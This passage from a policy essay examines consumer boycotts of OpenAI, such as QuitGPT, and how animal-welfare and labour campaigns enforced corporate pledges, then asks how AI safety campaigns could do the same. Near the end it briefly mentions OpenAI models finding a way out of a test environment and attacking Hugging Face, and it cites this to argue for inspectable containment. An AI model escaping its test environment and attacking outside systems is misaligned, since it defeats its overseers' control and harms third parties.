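King also found that companies with more media coverage were more likely to concede. A fall in the share price had a marginally significant effect, but it was no longer significant once he added coverage to the model. He took this as a sign that coverage was the more important cause. This is weak evidence, because his estimate for the price fall was 0.10 with or without coverage in the model. Journalists may also write more about boycotts that already look likely to succeed.

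King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, in *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), that the best predictor of a boycott's success is media attention, "not how many people sign onto a petition or how many consumers it mobilizes". He also suspected that boycotts were becoming so common that companies might do better to wait for media coverage to fade. His data end in 2005, before social media let small groups reach millions of people without newspaper coverage. No boycott in his sample got more than six further articles.

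### Does a specific demand help?

King's models include the size of the organisation, protests, celebrities, the topic, the number of targets, and the company's finances and reputation, but not how specific the demand was. They therefore don't test whether specific demands win more concessions, and the advice to make demands specific rests on individual cases and campaigners' judgement.

Two of King's examples fit that advice. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition demanded that Toyota withdraw an advertisement the coalition considered racist. Toyota withdrew it and announced a 35 per cent increase in its spending with minority businesses. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted Disney over its record of hiring Latino executives, and ended the boycott after Disney announced it would promote eight Latinos to top positions. Anyone could see whether the advertisement was still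 running, or count the promotions. But King used the Disney case to illustrate the effect of publicity, and both companies were famous enough to attract wide publicity.

A vague demand may even be easier to win, because the company can satisfy it with a gesture. In 1990, after a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television shows it disliked, the company bought newspaper advertisements defending its support for "traditional American values on television". McDonnell and King found a broader pattern in *Keeping Up Appearances*, with boycotted firms increasing their socially responsible activities. An AI developer could similarly respond to a boycott over military contracts by funding safety research. The research might be valuable, but a campaign with a specific demand could immediately say that the company hadn't met it. This is a reason to make specific demands even if they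 make a concession less likely.

### Why customers stay

People who think a company has behaved badly decide whether to join a boycott by considering whether they can make any difference, whether taking part would make them feel better about themselves, and what they would have to give up. Some worry about harming the company's workers. Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?* explains that a consumer can leave the sacrifice to others and still benefit if the boycott succeeds. Early participants have an extra reason to hesitate, since a company won't notice the first few people who leave.

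A boycott can also bring in new customers. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin American food company, praised President Trump, and Latino leaders called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", in which people buy more of a company's products to support it. News outlets published more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, but only 18 of them mentioned the buycott.

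Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) describes a study of the Goya boycott by Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu, who used the purchases of 33,486 households. Goya's sales rose 22 per cent over two weeks, and 56.4 per cent in heavily Republican counties. Latino customers, the company's most valuable group, didn't buy less. After three weeks the researchers could no longer detect an increase. These findings matched neither the headlines, which suggested a disaster for Goya, nor the chief executive's claim that sales had risen 1,000 per cent.

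Goya is an unusual case. Only 7 per cent of American households bought its products regularly, so few people could boycott it, but anyone could buy a can of beans in support. Some products, such as its adobo seasoning, also had no close substitute. ChatGPT has far more users who could leave, and its rivals offer similar products. A buycott might also be less effective, since a supporter who already subscribes can't easily buy a second subscription.

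A larger study had similar results to the Goya research. Danye Wang and two colleagues used store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020 to measure how shoppers reacted to bad news about a company's social or environmental conduct. University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) reports that a store often lost less than one visit a day, and that visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks. Wang named Target as an exception, because its sales had not recovered after a dispute over LGBTQ merchandise. The study measured reactions to news, not to organised boycotts, so a campaign with an easy action to recommend might do better, though it would still have to overcome strong habits.

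### QuitGPT's changing demands

QuitGPT began in early February 2026 as a protest against political donations. Filings showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund, according to Geo News' *'QuitGPT' explained* (2026). The organisers also objected to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) using a GPT-4 tool to screen résumés.

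An early copy of QuitGPT's website lists many other grievances, including users' mental health, advertising in ChatGPT and the environmental effects of data centres. But it gives only one condition for ending the boycott, which OpenAI could have met without changing ChatGPT. OpenAI's executives had to commit to stop all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund.

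The site called OpenAI's executives "Trump's biggest donors", which was accurate only for MAGA Inc.'s latest filing. Over the whole of 2025, Crypto.com gave the fund $30 million and the Brockmans gave $25 million, according to the site's own question-and-answer page.

At the end of February, the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down over limits on the use of the company's models. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract included "technical safeguards" against misuse. QuitGPT's organisers added demands about mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and in their later interview they no longer asked executives to stop giving to Republicans in general. They told *Raving Against the Machine* that their core goal was for OpenAI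 to "stop enabling authoritarianism", and that they wanted "significant proof" that the company was changing course.

The criticism widened again in June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a possible stock market listing. In a statement, the campaign compared the company to an algorithm that pursues short-term gains and ignores long-term consequences, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026). The article described broad complaints about OpenAI's power and political influence, but no new condition for ending the boycott. King studied only publicly traded companies. A listing could help the campaign, because bad publicity would then affect a publicly visible share price.

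OpenAI appears to have said little about the boycott. Mondo's *Poziv na bojkot ChatGPT platforme se širi mrežama* reported in the early weeks that the company remained silent. ABP Live's *Why Are People Boycotting ChatGPT?* reported that Brockman defended his donation as connected to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. The organisers say Altman later admitted to staff that he had mishandled the Pentagon agreement, but this admission isn't a concession because it doesn't change what the agreement allows. When an interviewer asked what the campaign had achieved, the organisers mentioned lost users, resignations and Altman's admission, but no demand that OpenAI had met.

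### Could anyone tell that OpenAI had complied?

QuitGPT's demand about donations is political and the easiest of its demands to check. The organisers learned about the Brockmans' $25 million from public filings, and another gift to MAGA Inc. should appear there too. But executives could still get around the demand. It doesn't say which executives it covers or whether it includes their spouses, although half of the $25 million came from Brockman's wife. An executive could also give to an organisation that doesn't have to name its donors.

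The demand is indirectly connected to AI safety. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported that Brockman gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that favours AI deregulation. If the fund helps defeat safety laws, developers will face fewer legal duties. But ending Brockman's donations would not itself make OpenAI's models safer.

Past boycotts give QuitGPT some reason for hope on this point. *Blacklisted Benefactors* found that boycotts significantly reduced targeted firms' campaign contributions, and that politicians refunded a larger share of the money. However, a board can easily tell its company to stop donating but has less control over what its president does with his own money.

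The demand about mass surveillance concerns safety in the broad sense, because it is meant to prevent a harmful use of AI, but it is much harder to check. Suppose a government agency buys location data from ten million phones and asks an OpenAI model to find everyone who attended a protest. OpenAI could argue that the agency did the surveillance and the model only sorted the results. Most of QuitGPT's supporters would disagree, but the demand doesn't settle the question. Since the agreement covers classified networks, the public might never learn that the search took place.

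Autonomous weapons raise the same two problems. If a model selects 200 targets and an officer approves the whole list in ten minutes, a human is formally in charge, but whether the weapon system is autonomous depends on how much judgement the officer exercised. An outsider can check whether OpenAI has published a policy against such weapons, but can't observe how the officer reviewed the targets.

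QuitGPT has promised to continue the boycott until OpenAI's compliance is "met and verified". Journalists could verify most of the donations from filings, but nobody without a security clearance could verify the limits on military use. The organisers didn't say in the interview who would do the verifying or what evidence they would accept.

They could ask OpenAI to publish the contract clauses on surveillance and weapons, with definitions that cover cases like these. They could also ask for a reviewer with clearance to state publicly each year whether anyone had broken the clauses. Neither OpenAI nor the military unit using the models should be able to dismiss the reviewer. OpenAI would need the Pentagon to agree to this, but it could refuse to renew the contract otherwise.

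### What the participation figures count

Early news stories credited QuitGPT with 17,000 pledges, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Within weeks, Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) described 700,000 people who had pledged to cancel subscriptions. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who promoted the boycott, wrote that 700,000 had "joined" it, in a text reproduced in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*. The early website used the looser phrase "taken action", which a note defined as sharing on social media or joining on the site.

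The early March figure of 1.5 million combined cancellations, shares and sign-ups. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported it as 1.5 million cancelled paid subscriptions, out of 2.5 million people who had taken some action. Other people claimed that all 2.5 million had stopped using ChatGPT. TechRounder traced that claim to QuitGPT's website, which said only that 2.5 million people had "taken action" and called the figure an estimate from website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data". By June the site claimed four million on the same basis.

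The organisers estimate just over 200,000 direct cancellations, less than 5 per cent of the 4.5 million people they say have joined. The lower figure is probably more useful. *Raving Against the Machine* published both figures but confused them in its introduction, where it credited the campaign with mobilising over four million people to cancel subscriptions.

The confusion matters because each measure can rise without the next. If one person signs a pledge, shares two posts and deletes the app, an estimate that adds up signatures, shares and app data might count that person several times. A pledge shows that someone supported the campaign when they signed, but not that OpenAI has lost a customer, since people who have never used ChatGPT can also sign.

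App deletions are closer to a change in behaviour. The organisers say ChatGPT uninstalls rose by almost 600 per cent after the Pentagon agreement. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, a 600 per cent rise means seven in a thousand. The importance of this large jump depends on how long it lasted and how many people came back. People who delete the app can still use ChatGPT in a browser, and subscribers keep paying until they cancel.

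The revenue OpenAI loses from a cancellation depends on the plan and on how long the customer stays away. If 200,000 people each stopped paying $20 a month for a year, OpenAI would lose $48 million. The organisers claim that their cancellations reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, which is $7,500 per customer and about 31 times that $48 million. OpenAI had no public share price, so the $1.5 billion figure must come from a model of what investors think future revenue is worth.

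Scott Galloway, a New York University professor who later redirected his own boycott towards ChatGPT, published a more elaborate estimate. Fortune (2026) reported that he assumed 5 per cent of page views on his campaign's websites led to cancellations, and that each visitor who cancelled dropped two subscriptions worth a combined $30 a month. Each page view therefore added $18 to his annual total, which had reached about $248 million. At a 1 per cent cancellation rate, the total would be about $50 million. Fortune noted that nobody had verified the estimate.

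These claimed numbers are small relative to ChatGPT's user base. AI CERTs reports that ChatGPT has 800 to 900 million weekly users and an estimated 15 to 35 million paying subscribers. On those rough numbers, even if all 4.5 million claimed participants had used ChatGPT, they would equal about half of one per cent of weekly users. The 200,000 cancellations would be between 0.6 and 1.3 per cent of subscribers.

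When free users leave, a company that spends more than it earns may save money in the short run, because answering their questions uses computing power. It would still lose advertising revenue and the chance to sell them subscriptions later. Bregman's argument that OpenAI was vulnerable because it spent three dollars for every dollar it earned may therefore be weaker for free users. QuitGPT said on its website that ChatGPT was losing market share before the boycott had much time to work, so a further decline wouldn't show that the campaign caused it.

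Some smaller actions are easier to check. The organisers say one person at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over a million dollars a year. The university will either cancel the contract or keep it. If it cancels, OpenAI will lose as much revenue as if about 4,200 people left a $20-a-month plan.

The large participation figures can still help the campaign. If King is right, QuitGPT's best chance of a concession comes from publicity, and a claim of millions of participants makes a good headline. Its organisers say their first Instagram post got 20 million views. But the value of publicity also gives them a reason to count participants as broadly as possible, so journalists have reason to check what they are counting.

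### Choosing the target and the condition for returning

Bregman believes that the most effective boycotts are "narrow" and "easy", and that anyone can switch from ChatGPT to a rival in ten seconds. MediaPost doubted that most people understood AI products well enough to boycott them or had anywhere else to go. Switching is probably easy for someone who asks for recipes and harder for someone with years of saved conversations. FOX 4 reported that analysts were advising people to download their conversations before leaving.

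King's analysis of concessions provides some evidence for targeting a single company. Boycotts of several companies at once were significantly less likely to succeed, and this effect was statistically stronger than that of media coverage. King didn't explain it, but a company may find it easier to refuse when its competitors are refusing too, and customers may find it harder to leave when the boycott covers all the alternatives.

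In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called for a boycott in September because he thought the leading developers had no serious plan to control the risks of their technology. Unlike QuitGPT's argument, his is entirely about safety, but he targets a whole industry and offered to end the boycott if the companies "get their house in order". He wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust. If a developer claimed that its models were trustworthy, Marcus would have no agreed test to disprove it.

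A 2024 proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, gave individual customers more control. It tied a boycott of OpenAI to "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published that June. The employees asked AI companies not to use employment agreements to silence criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and protection for people who go public after other channels have failed.

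Under the proposal, each participant decides what OpenAI must do before they return. One customer might wait until the company signs the letter, another until it publishes its standard agreement for departing staff, and a third until an independent body confirms that the reporting system works. An outsider could check all three conditions. "A culture of open criticism" would be a much worse condition because outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had met it.

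Letting participants set their own conditions rewards partial progress. Suppose 1,000 people join and 400 ask only for a signature. OpenAI could win back those 400 customers by signing, whereas a company that met only one of QuitGPT's demands would still face the whole boycott. Participants also don't have to agree on one compromise before acting together. But if they keep their conditions to themselves, OpenAI can't tell what a concession would gain. Journalists will also struggle to explain many different demands in a headline.

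Critics of such a boycott can fairly ask why it singles out OpenAI when the letter was addressed to AI companies in general. Customers might leave for a rival that treats whistleblowers just as badly. QuitGPT faces the same complaint. Its website accepted that Elon Musk's AI company was "way worse", but said hardly anyone used that company's chatbot. That makes OpenAI a useful target but doesn't justify targeting it alone. A fairer rule would be to buy from any developer that has met the condition. If none has, the boycotters could start with the largest and promise in advance to treat the others the same way.

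The other risk is that participants change their conditions after the company meets them. A customer who promised to return if OpenAI signed a commitment can decide, once it signs, that signing isn't enough. If many people do this, the company learns that it gains nothing from concessions. Letting people choose their conditions privately makes the problem worse, because nobody else can see the conditions change. QuitGPT's conditions changed publicly. In February the campaign would have stopped if executives had promised to end their donations, but by the time of the later interview that promise would have met only some of its demands. The organisers had a good reason for the change, since OpenAI had signed the Pentagon agreement in the meantime. They could have responded to the agreement and kept their credibility by dating each version of their demands and starting a separate boycott over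 it.

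## How have campaigns in other industries enforced promises?

Companies usually give in to a campaign by making a promise, which the campaigners then need a way to enforce. Animal welfare groups and trade unions have more experience of enforcing promises than AI safety groups do. According to Lewis Bollard's article *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* (Open Philanthropy, 2025), more than 2,700 companies have pledged to stop using eggs from caged hens, and hundreds of them missed their deadlines. In Bangladesh, unions got clothing brands to sign a contract on factory safety and later took two of them to arbitration under it.

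### How a cage-free campaign works

Campaigners usually start with a big egg buyer, such as a supermarket or restaurant chain, because farmers rarely replace their cages unless their customers insist. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a research review for animal advocates, reports that campaigns now focus on multinationals because one company's decision affects many farms and competitors may copy it.

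The campaigners then ask for one change, that the company use only cage-free eggs. A parallel campaign for chickens raised for meat, the Better Chicken Commitment, has five requirements: more space, better housing, more humane slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64 per cent of the egg pledges due by the end of 2025, but only 6 per cent of the chicken pledges. The simpler egg demand probably explains only part of the gap, because the egg campaigns began years earlier and slower-growing birds cost farmers more to raise. But five requirements are harder to track than one, and 76 per cent of the companies with chicken pledges due by then had published nothing about their progress.

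Campaigners often begin by talking to the company. They point out that its competitors have already pledged, and they offer introductions to suppliers and help with planning. If the company refuses, they can organise protests, seek critical press coverage and build shareholder pressure. They can also put pressure on its business partners, which Faunalytics calls secondary targeting. A supermarket that ignores protesters may listen to a supplier or major customer that doesn't want to be associated with it. Some groups take a hard line while others offer help, so the company always has someone to settle with.

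A successful campaign ends with a public pledge and a date. Companies made most of the egg pledges from 2015 onwards, and more than 1,000 of them, about 40 per cent, were due in 2025. According to Faunalytics, many companies chose their deadlines under pressure or copied a common benchmark, without working out how long the change would take. The leading American restaurants and convenience stores that kept their pledges took an average of 6.57 years. A deadline of nine or ten years therefore seems generous, but the average excludes companies that never finished.

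A distant deadline makes a pledge easier to win, because the executives who sign it may have left by the time it falls due. But it also means campaigners can't say for years that the company has broken its word. OpenAI's 20 per cent compute pledge had the same weakness. The Humane League, one of the main cage-free campaign groups, now suggests annual targets for companies that missed their deadlines.

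### Did the companies keep their egg pledges?

The 64 per cent figure comes from Chicken Watch, a tracker used by the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups. Companies had fulfilled 93 per cent of pledges due in 2024. Because the 64 per cent includes older pledges, the share for pledges due in 2025 must be lower. For example, if 1,000 pledges were due in 2025 and 700 were due earlier, and companies had fulfilled 93 per cent of the older ones (651), an overall share of 64 per cent would mean they had fulfilled only 437 of the 2025 pledges. Both published figures also include companies that finished late.

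Chicken Watch counts pledges, so a small café chain's counts as much as Walmart's. In a comment under the announcement *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, a reader asked the alliance to report the share of hens or eggs instead, because a count of companies could overstate progress if the biggest buyers were falling behind. That seems to have happened in the United States, where Walmart, Kroger and Target all retreated from their pledges.

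EggTrack, a separate tracker run by the charity Compassion in World Farming, measures how far companies have moved towards cage-free eggs. Its 2025 edition covers 852 pledges by 602 companies and puts the average transition at 85 per cent, up from 75 per cent in 2023, according to MGR Online's *EGGTRACK 2025*. Both trackers can be accurate, because a company whose eggs are 90 per cent cage-free has broken a promise to reach 100 per cent, even though most of the hens it promised to help are out of cages.

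Outsiders depend heavily on the company's word even for egg pledges, which are about as easy to check as corporate promises get. Faunalytics describes an egg pledge as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free. Campaigners may confirm the announcement by reading the company's reports, asking a supplier or using an outside audit, but these checks differ a lot in strength.

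People also dispute what counts as keeping a promise. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs more than 4,900 shops in airports and stations, for reaching 100 per cent cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia, physical cage-free eggs made up only 62 per cent of the company's reported total, and the announcement also welcomed its first report of egg credits. These credits let a company offset caged eggs in one place by paying for cage-free eggs in another. That may help just as many hens, but a customer in an Asian airport could still be eating a caged egg from a company that reports being 100 per cent cage-free. The alliance praised the company for publishing the breakdown.

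### What happened to the companies that missed

Most companies that missed the 2025 cage-free deadline set a later date, narrowed the pledge, withdrew it or stopped reporting. Sodexo, a catering company, extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in countries where cage-free supply is still developing. Kraft Heinz issued a policy in September 2026 that covers only North America and Europe. Unilever reached 100 per cent in those two regions but said it would end its global pledge; its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7 per cent. These examples come from Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release about a protest in Bangkok, which drew its figures from the companies' own reports. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 per cent of its American hotels met its pledge in 2025 and that none in Greater China did.

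Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their policies and stopped reporting, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). The group listed both companies in a "Hall of Shame".

Companies that fell short blamed weak demand, high prices and a shortage of eggs after outbreaks of bird flu. Bollard tested the price argument by comparing shops. In Chicago, Target's cheapest cage-free eggs cost $4.69 a dozen and its cheapest caged eggs $2.99. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold a dozen cage-free eggs for $2.99. He concluded that the extra production cost, about 19 cents a dozen, can't explain the difference, and that shops charge more for cage-free eggs because some customers will pay it. A few prices on one day don't prove this for the whole country, but Bollard found the same pattern at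 every other chain he checked. The comparison also suggests that Michigan's law was more effective than Target's pledge.

Courts can't easily enforce such a pledge. A reader of Bollard's article found that Target's 2016 cage-free pledge applied "pending available supply", and that the company later called it a goal. Another reader replied that the pledge probably wasn't a contract, because nobody had given Target anything in return. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract, but usually for someone who relied on a clear promise and lost something as a result. It's hard to see who would qualify here, because the pledge was meant to benefit hens, which can't sue.

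Campaigners therefore have to enforce a pledge with the same pressure they used to win it, and the results have been mixed. Faunalytics counts the campaign against Ahold Delhaize, a large supermarket group, as a success because the company recommitted to going cage-free by 2032. But Bollard had reported earlier that the company had delayed its deadline from 2025 to 2032. If both accounts are right, the campaign won a date the company had already chosen. "Recommitted" then overstates the result, although the new commitment may have been firmer.

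The pledges still seem to have done a lot of good. About 45 per cent of American hens lived outside cages by May 2025, compared with about 13 per cent a decade earlier. State laws account for some of that increase. Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years that linked each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens outside cages, after accounting for legislation. The study can't rule out every other cause, but a campaign that wins hundreds of pledges and sees a third of them broken may still achieve more than one that wins a handful that are all kept.

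### Bangladesh before Rana Plaza

Unions had written most of the Bangladesh Accord before the disaster that made brands sign it. *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two of the groups involved, begins with a fire that killed 21 workers at the Garib & Garib sweater factory in February 2010. Labour groups published a list of safety measures that April, and after another fire killed 29 people in December, they began negotiating an agreement with brands.

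PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed the agreement in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed in September. Gap worked on the text for months but decided in October to run its own programme instead. The agreement needed four major buyers to take effect, and no others would join, even after more than 112 workers died in a fire at the Tazreen factory in November.

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within two weeks the unions issued a revised text and gave brands until 15 May to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, agreed on 13 May, and almost forty companies followed over the next few days.

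These brands already had factories inspected, but campaigners objected that the brands controlled the inspections and kept the results to themselves. Some buyers claimed that they had found hazards at Garib & Garib before the fire and stopped ordering from it. They didn't tell other buyers or the government, so the factory kept operating and its workers stayed in danger. The Maquila Solidarity Network later claimed that industry auditors had repeatedly inspected the factories in almost every mass-fatality disaster in Bangladesh's garment industry, including those in Rana Plaza. The network had helped create the alternative to this system, so it had reason to stress the system's failures. But the deaths show that the audits hadn't kept workers out of lethal buildings.

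### What the brands signed

The brands, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and several Bangladeshi unions signed the Accord, with four labour rights groups as witnesses. The campaigners' history reports four Bangladeshi federations, while International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* reports eight unions. The number of signatory brands rose from about 40 to 220 by July 2015.

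The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is only seven pages long, and most of its clauses specify who must act and by when. A committee appointed a safety inspector who couldn't work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee had equal numbers of company and union representatives, and a chair from the International Labour Organization. It could remove the inspector for misconduct or incompetence, but couldn't interfere with the inspection schedule or the publication of reports. A brand could ask the inspector to recognise its own inspections, but the Accord's staff still had to inspect each factory at least once.

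Under the Accord, the inspector had two weeks to write a report and give it to the factory's managers, the workers' representatives and the brands. The report and any repair plan had to be made public within six weeks. The Accord also published a list of all the factories, but it didn't show which brand bought from which, information the brands wanted to keep secret.

The Accord required brands to make their suppliers carry out repairs on a compulsory timetable, and to stop buying from any factory that still refused after a warning. Because this could have pushed the whole cost onto factory owners and workers, brands also had to agree prices or other financing that made repairs affordable, and to make factories keep paying workers for up to six months while they were closed. Workers gained the right to refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe. The campaigners argue that this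 right would have saved the workers at Rana Plaza, who went back in after managers had closed the building.

If a union believed that a brand had broken the Accord, it could complain to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the company's home country could enforce the result. The Accord avoided the problem with Target's egg pledge because it had another party who could sue.

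### Repairs and arbitration

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) used the Accord's inspection data to report 131,953 serious fire, structural and electrical hazards at 1,621 factories. The Accord had verified repairs to 97,235 of them, or 74 per cent. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* gives about 84 per cent, possibly because it counts only hazards from the first inspections, which Anner tracks separately. Many factories missed their repair deadlines. After five years, only 961 of the 1,621 had fixed at least 85 per cent of the hazards from their first inspection.

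The Accord dropped 96 factories that failed to make repairs, and none of the signatory brands could buy from them afterwards. The risk of losing up to 220 customers at once gives a factory a much stronger reason to install fire doors than the risk of losing one, which it can try to replace.

In 2016 the two global unions took two brands to arbitration at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that the cases concerned whether the brands had made suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had agreed terms that let suppliers afford the repairs. One brand settled in December 2017. According to IndustriALL, the other agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 per factory, and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's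 *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the tribunal closed both cases in July 2018.

The settlements show that unions could use the contract to make a multinational pay. But the tribunal kept the brands' names confidential, so neither faced the public embarrassment that campaigns usually depend on. And because both cases settled, the tribunal never ruled on how much a brand has to pay before repairs count as affordable.

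It's also hard to know how much the threat of arbitration mattered. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, without the union partners that the European brands had. Devex reports that Alliance factories had fixed 90 per cent of their hazards, a higher share than Accord factories, and that the Alliance had dropped 168 suppliers. The two programmes covered different factories and each counted its own repairs, so these figures don't show that the Alliance was better. Both inspected factories, set repair plans and cut off suppliers that refused. These shared features may explain most of the repairs, with arbitration as a backup for brands that didn't do their part. The Alliance might also have been weaker if it hadn't had to compete with the Accord.

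Devex quotes the Clean Clothes Campaign's estimate that about 40 garment workers died in safety-related incidents at factories in the five years after Rana Plaza. That is far fewer than 1,100, but most of the earlier deaths happened in a single building, and five years without such a collapse could partly be luck, so the repairs are better evidence. Brands have kept renewing the agreement, and 300 had signed its international successor, which also covers Pakistan, by September 2026.

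### Why auditors miss violations

Research on factory audits suggests that Bangladesh was not an exception. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause studied Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. They found that monitoring alone brought limited improvement, and that conditions improved much more where Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work better and raise quality. If a factory's schedules are chaotic, its managers will keep demanding illegal overtime even if auditors repeatedly report it.

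Auditors also differ in what they report. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when they had visited the same factory before, and when the team was less trained, less experienced or all male.

The researchers could count only the violations that auditors reported. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might have fewer reported violations because they run better factories. That doesn't explain as well why better-trained auditors report more violations, since sending a better-trained auditor doesn't make a factory more dangerous. More likely, some auditors overlook problems, or become reluctant to report people they know or people who pay them.

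Even a good auditor is in a workplace for only a few days a year, so the Fair Food Program relies on the workers, who are there all the time. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, created the programme. Since 2011 it has covered most of the state's tomato growers. Workers learn their rights during paid time and can call a complaint line at any hour. A separate monitoring body investigates the complaints and audits the farms. Buyers including McDonald's and Walmart have signed binding agreements to pay a small premium on each pound of tomatoes and to stop buying from any grower the programme suspends.

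Workers' complaints have force only if buyers are willing to stop buying. Otherwise, a grower could ignore the complaints or fire the workers who made them. Buyers, in turn, need the complaints to know when to stop buying. The Accord had both features too, though it relied more on engineers, which makes sense because a worker can smell smoke but can't easily tell whether a pillar is overloaded.

### Would the same methods work on AI developers?

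AI safety groups have good reasons to try. Developers have already made public promises, so campaigners can start with enforcement. Bollard estimates that fewer than a thousand full-time advocates worldwide persuaded thousands of food companies, while only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks. The Accord also suggests an answer to the common complaint that safety puts a company at a disadvantage, because competitors signed the same contract at the same time.

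But having few targets has drawbacks too. When McDonald's went cage-free, the hens in its supply chain benefited whether or not Subway did the same. If most AI developers refuse to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but one releases such a model anyway, much of the benefit is lost. A fulfilment rate of 64 per cent is respectable for cage-free promises but could be close to useless for a risk like that. Other AI safety promises are more like the cage-free ones, since each developer that gives its staff a safe way to report problems makes its own models a little safer, whatever its rivals do.

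The threat to stop buying is also weaker against AI developers. Accord brands could drop 96 factories because they had more than 1,500 others. A bank that drops one AI developer has only a few others to choose from, and perhaps none that meets its conditions. Still, large customers are probably the closest equivalent to the clothing brands, and campaigns could reach them through secondary targeting. A campaign could ask universities, hospitals and banks to put a clause in their contracts allowing them to suspend payment if the developer releases a model without publishing an outside test report. The customer could check whether the report existed without understanding the model. Cloud companies would have more influence, but some of the largest have invested in the developers whose models they host.

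Building inspectors know what a safe building looks like. They can check whether a fire door opens, and an engineer knows how to fix one that doesn't. An AI model, however, can pass every test because the testers didn't find the right prompt, and if it fails, there may be nobody who knows how to fix it within six weeks, or at all. No inspector can therefore certify the "safe model" that a campaign demands, and a developer could meet the demand with a reassuring report.

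A campaign can ask about things that are easier to inspect, as a fire door is, such as whether an outside evaluator tested the model before release, who could copy its weights, or whether a test environment was connected to the internet. These checks wouldn't catch everything, and an inspector might have missed the way out that OpenAI's models found before they attacked Hugging Face. But many engineers know how to examine a computer network, while far fewer people can agree on whether a model is likely to deceive its users.

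Careful drafting can partly resolve the conflict between disclosure and secrecy. The Accord published hazards without revealing which brand bought from which factory, and the redrafted testing agreement similarly lets an evaluator black out dangerous details. But a factory worker can see a locked exit, whereas people outside an AI company often don't know that a model exists, so employees are especially valuable as witnesses. The anonymous reporting system that the Right to Warn letter asked for would supply only about half of what the Fair Food Program has. It would still need a customer, regulator or contract that penalizes the company if a report turns out to be true. Employees who hold valuable shares may also be more reluctant to report than tomato pickers, because they could lose money if buyers leave, and they can't report a danger that nobody in the company has noticed.

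Under the testing agreement set out earlier, the developer pays an outside evaluator. The audit research found that factory auditors reported fewer violations under this kind of arrangement. The developer could instead pay a fixed sum into a fund, and the panel that hears complaints could choose the evaluator and replace the testers every year or two. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators go easy on developers that pay them, but changing who pays would add so little cost that a campaign needn't wait for a study.

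A campaign also needs someone who can enforce the contract. In Bangladesh, trade unions enforced it, and they had the money and patience for two years of arbitration. Few AI safety groups could sign on behalf of a developer's whole workforce, but a group that promised to end a boycott in return for a signed agreement might have a stronger argument that it had a contract than a group that only accepted a pledge. A lawyer would have to check this before anyone relied on it.

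Timing may be the hardest part of the Accord to copy. Two brands signed before Rana Plaza, and almost forty signed in the weeks after it. An AI safety campaign can't sensibly wait for a disaster that kills 1,100 people, as Rana Plaza did, and the worst accidents it worries about could be far larger. But it can prepare for smaller accidents. The unions could set brands a deadline three weeks after the collapse because they had already spent three years on the text. After the attack on Hugging Face, a campaign with a finished agreement on containing models during tests could have sent it to every developer that week.

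## What can shareholders demand of AI companies?

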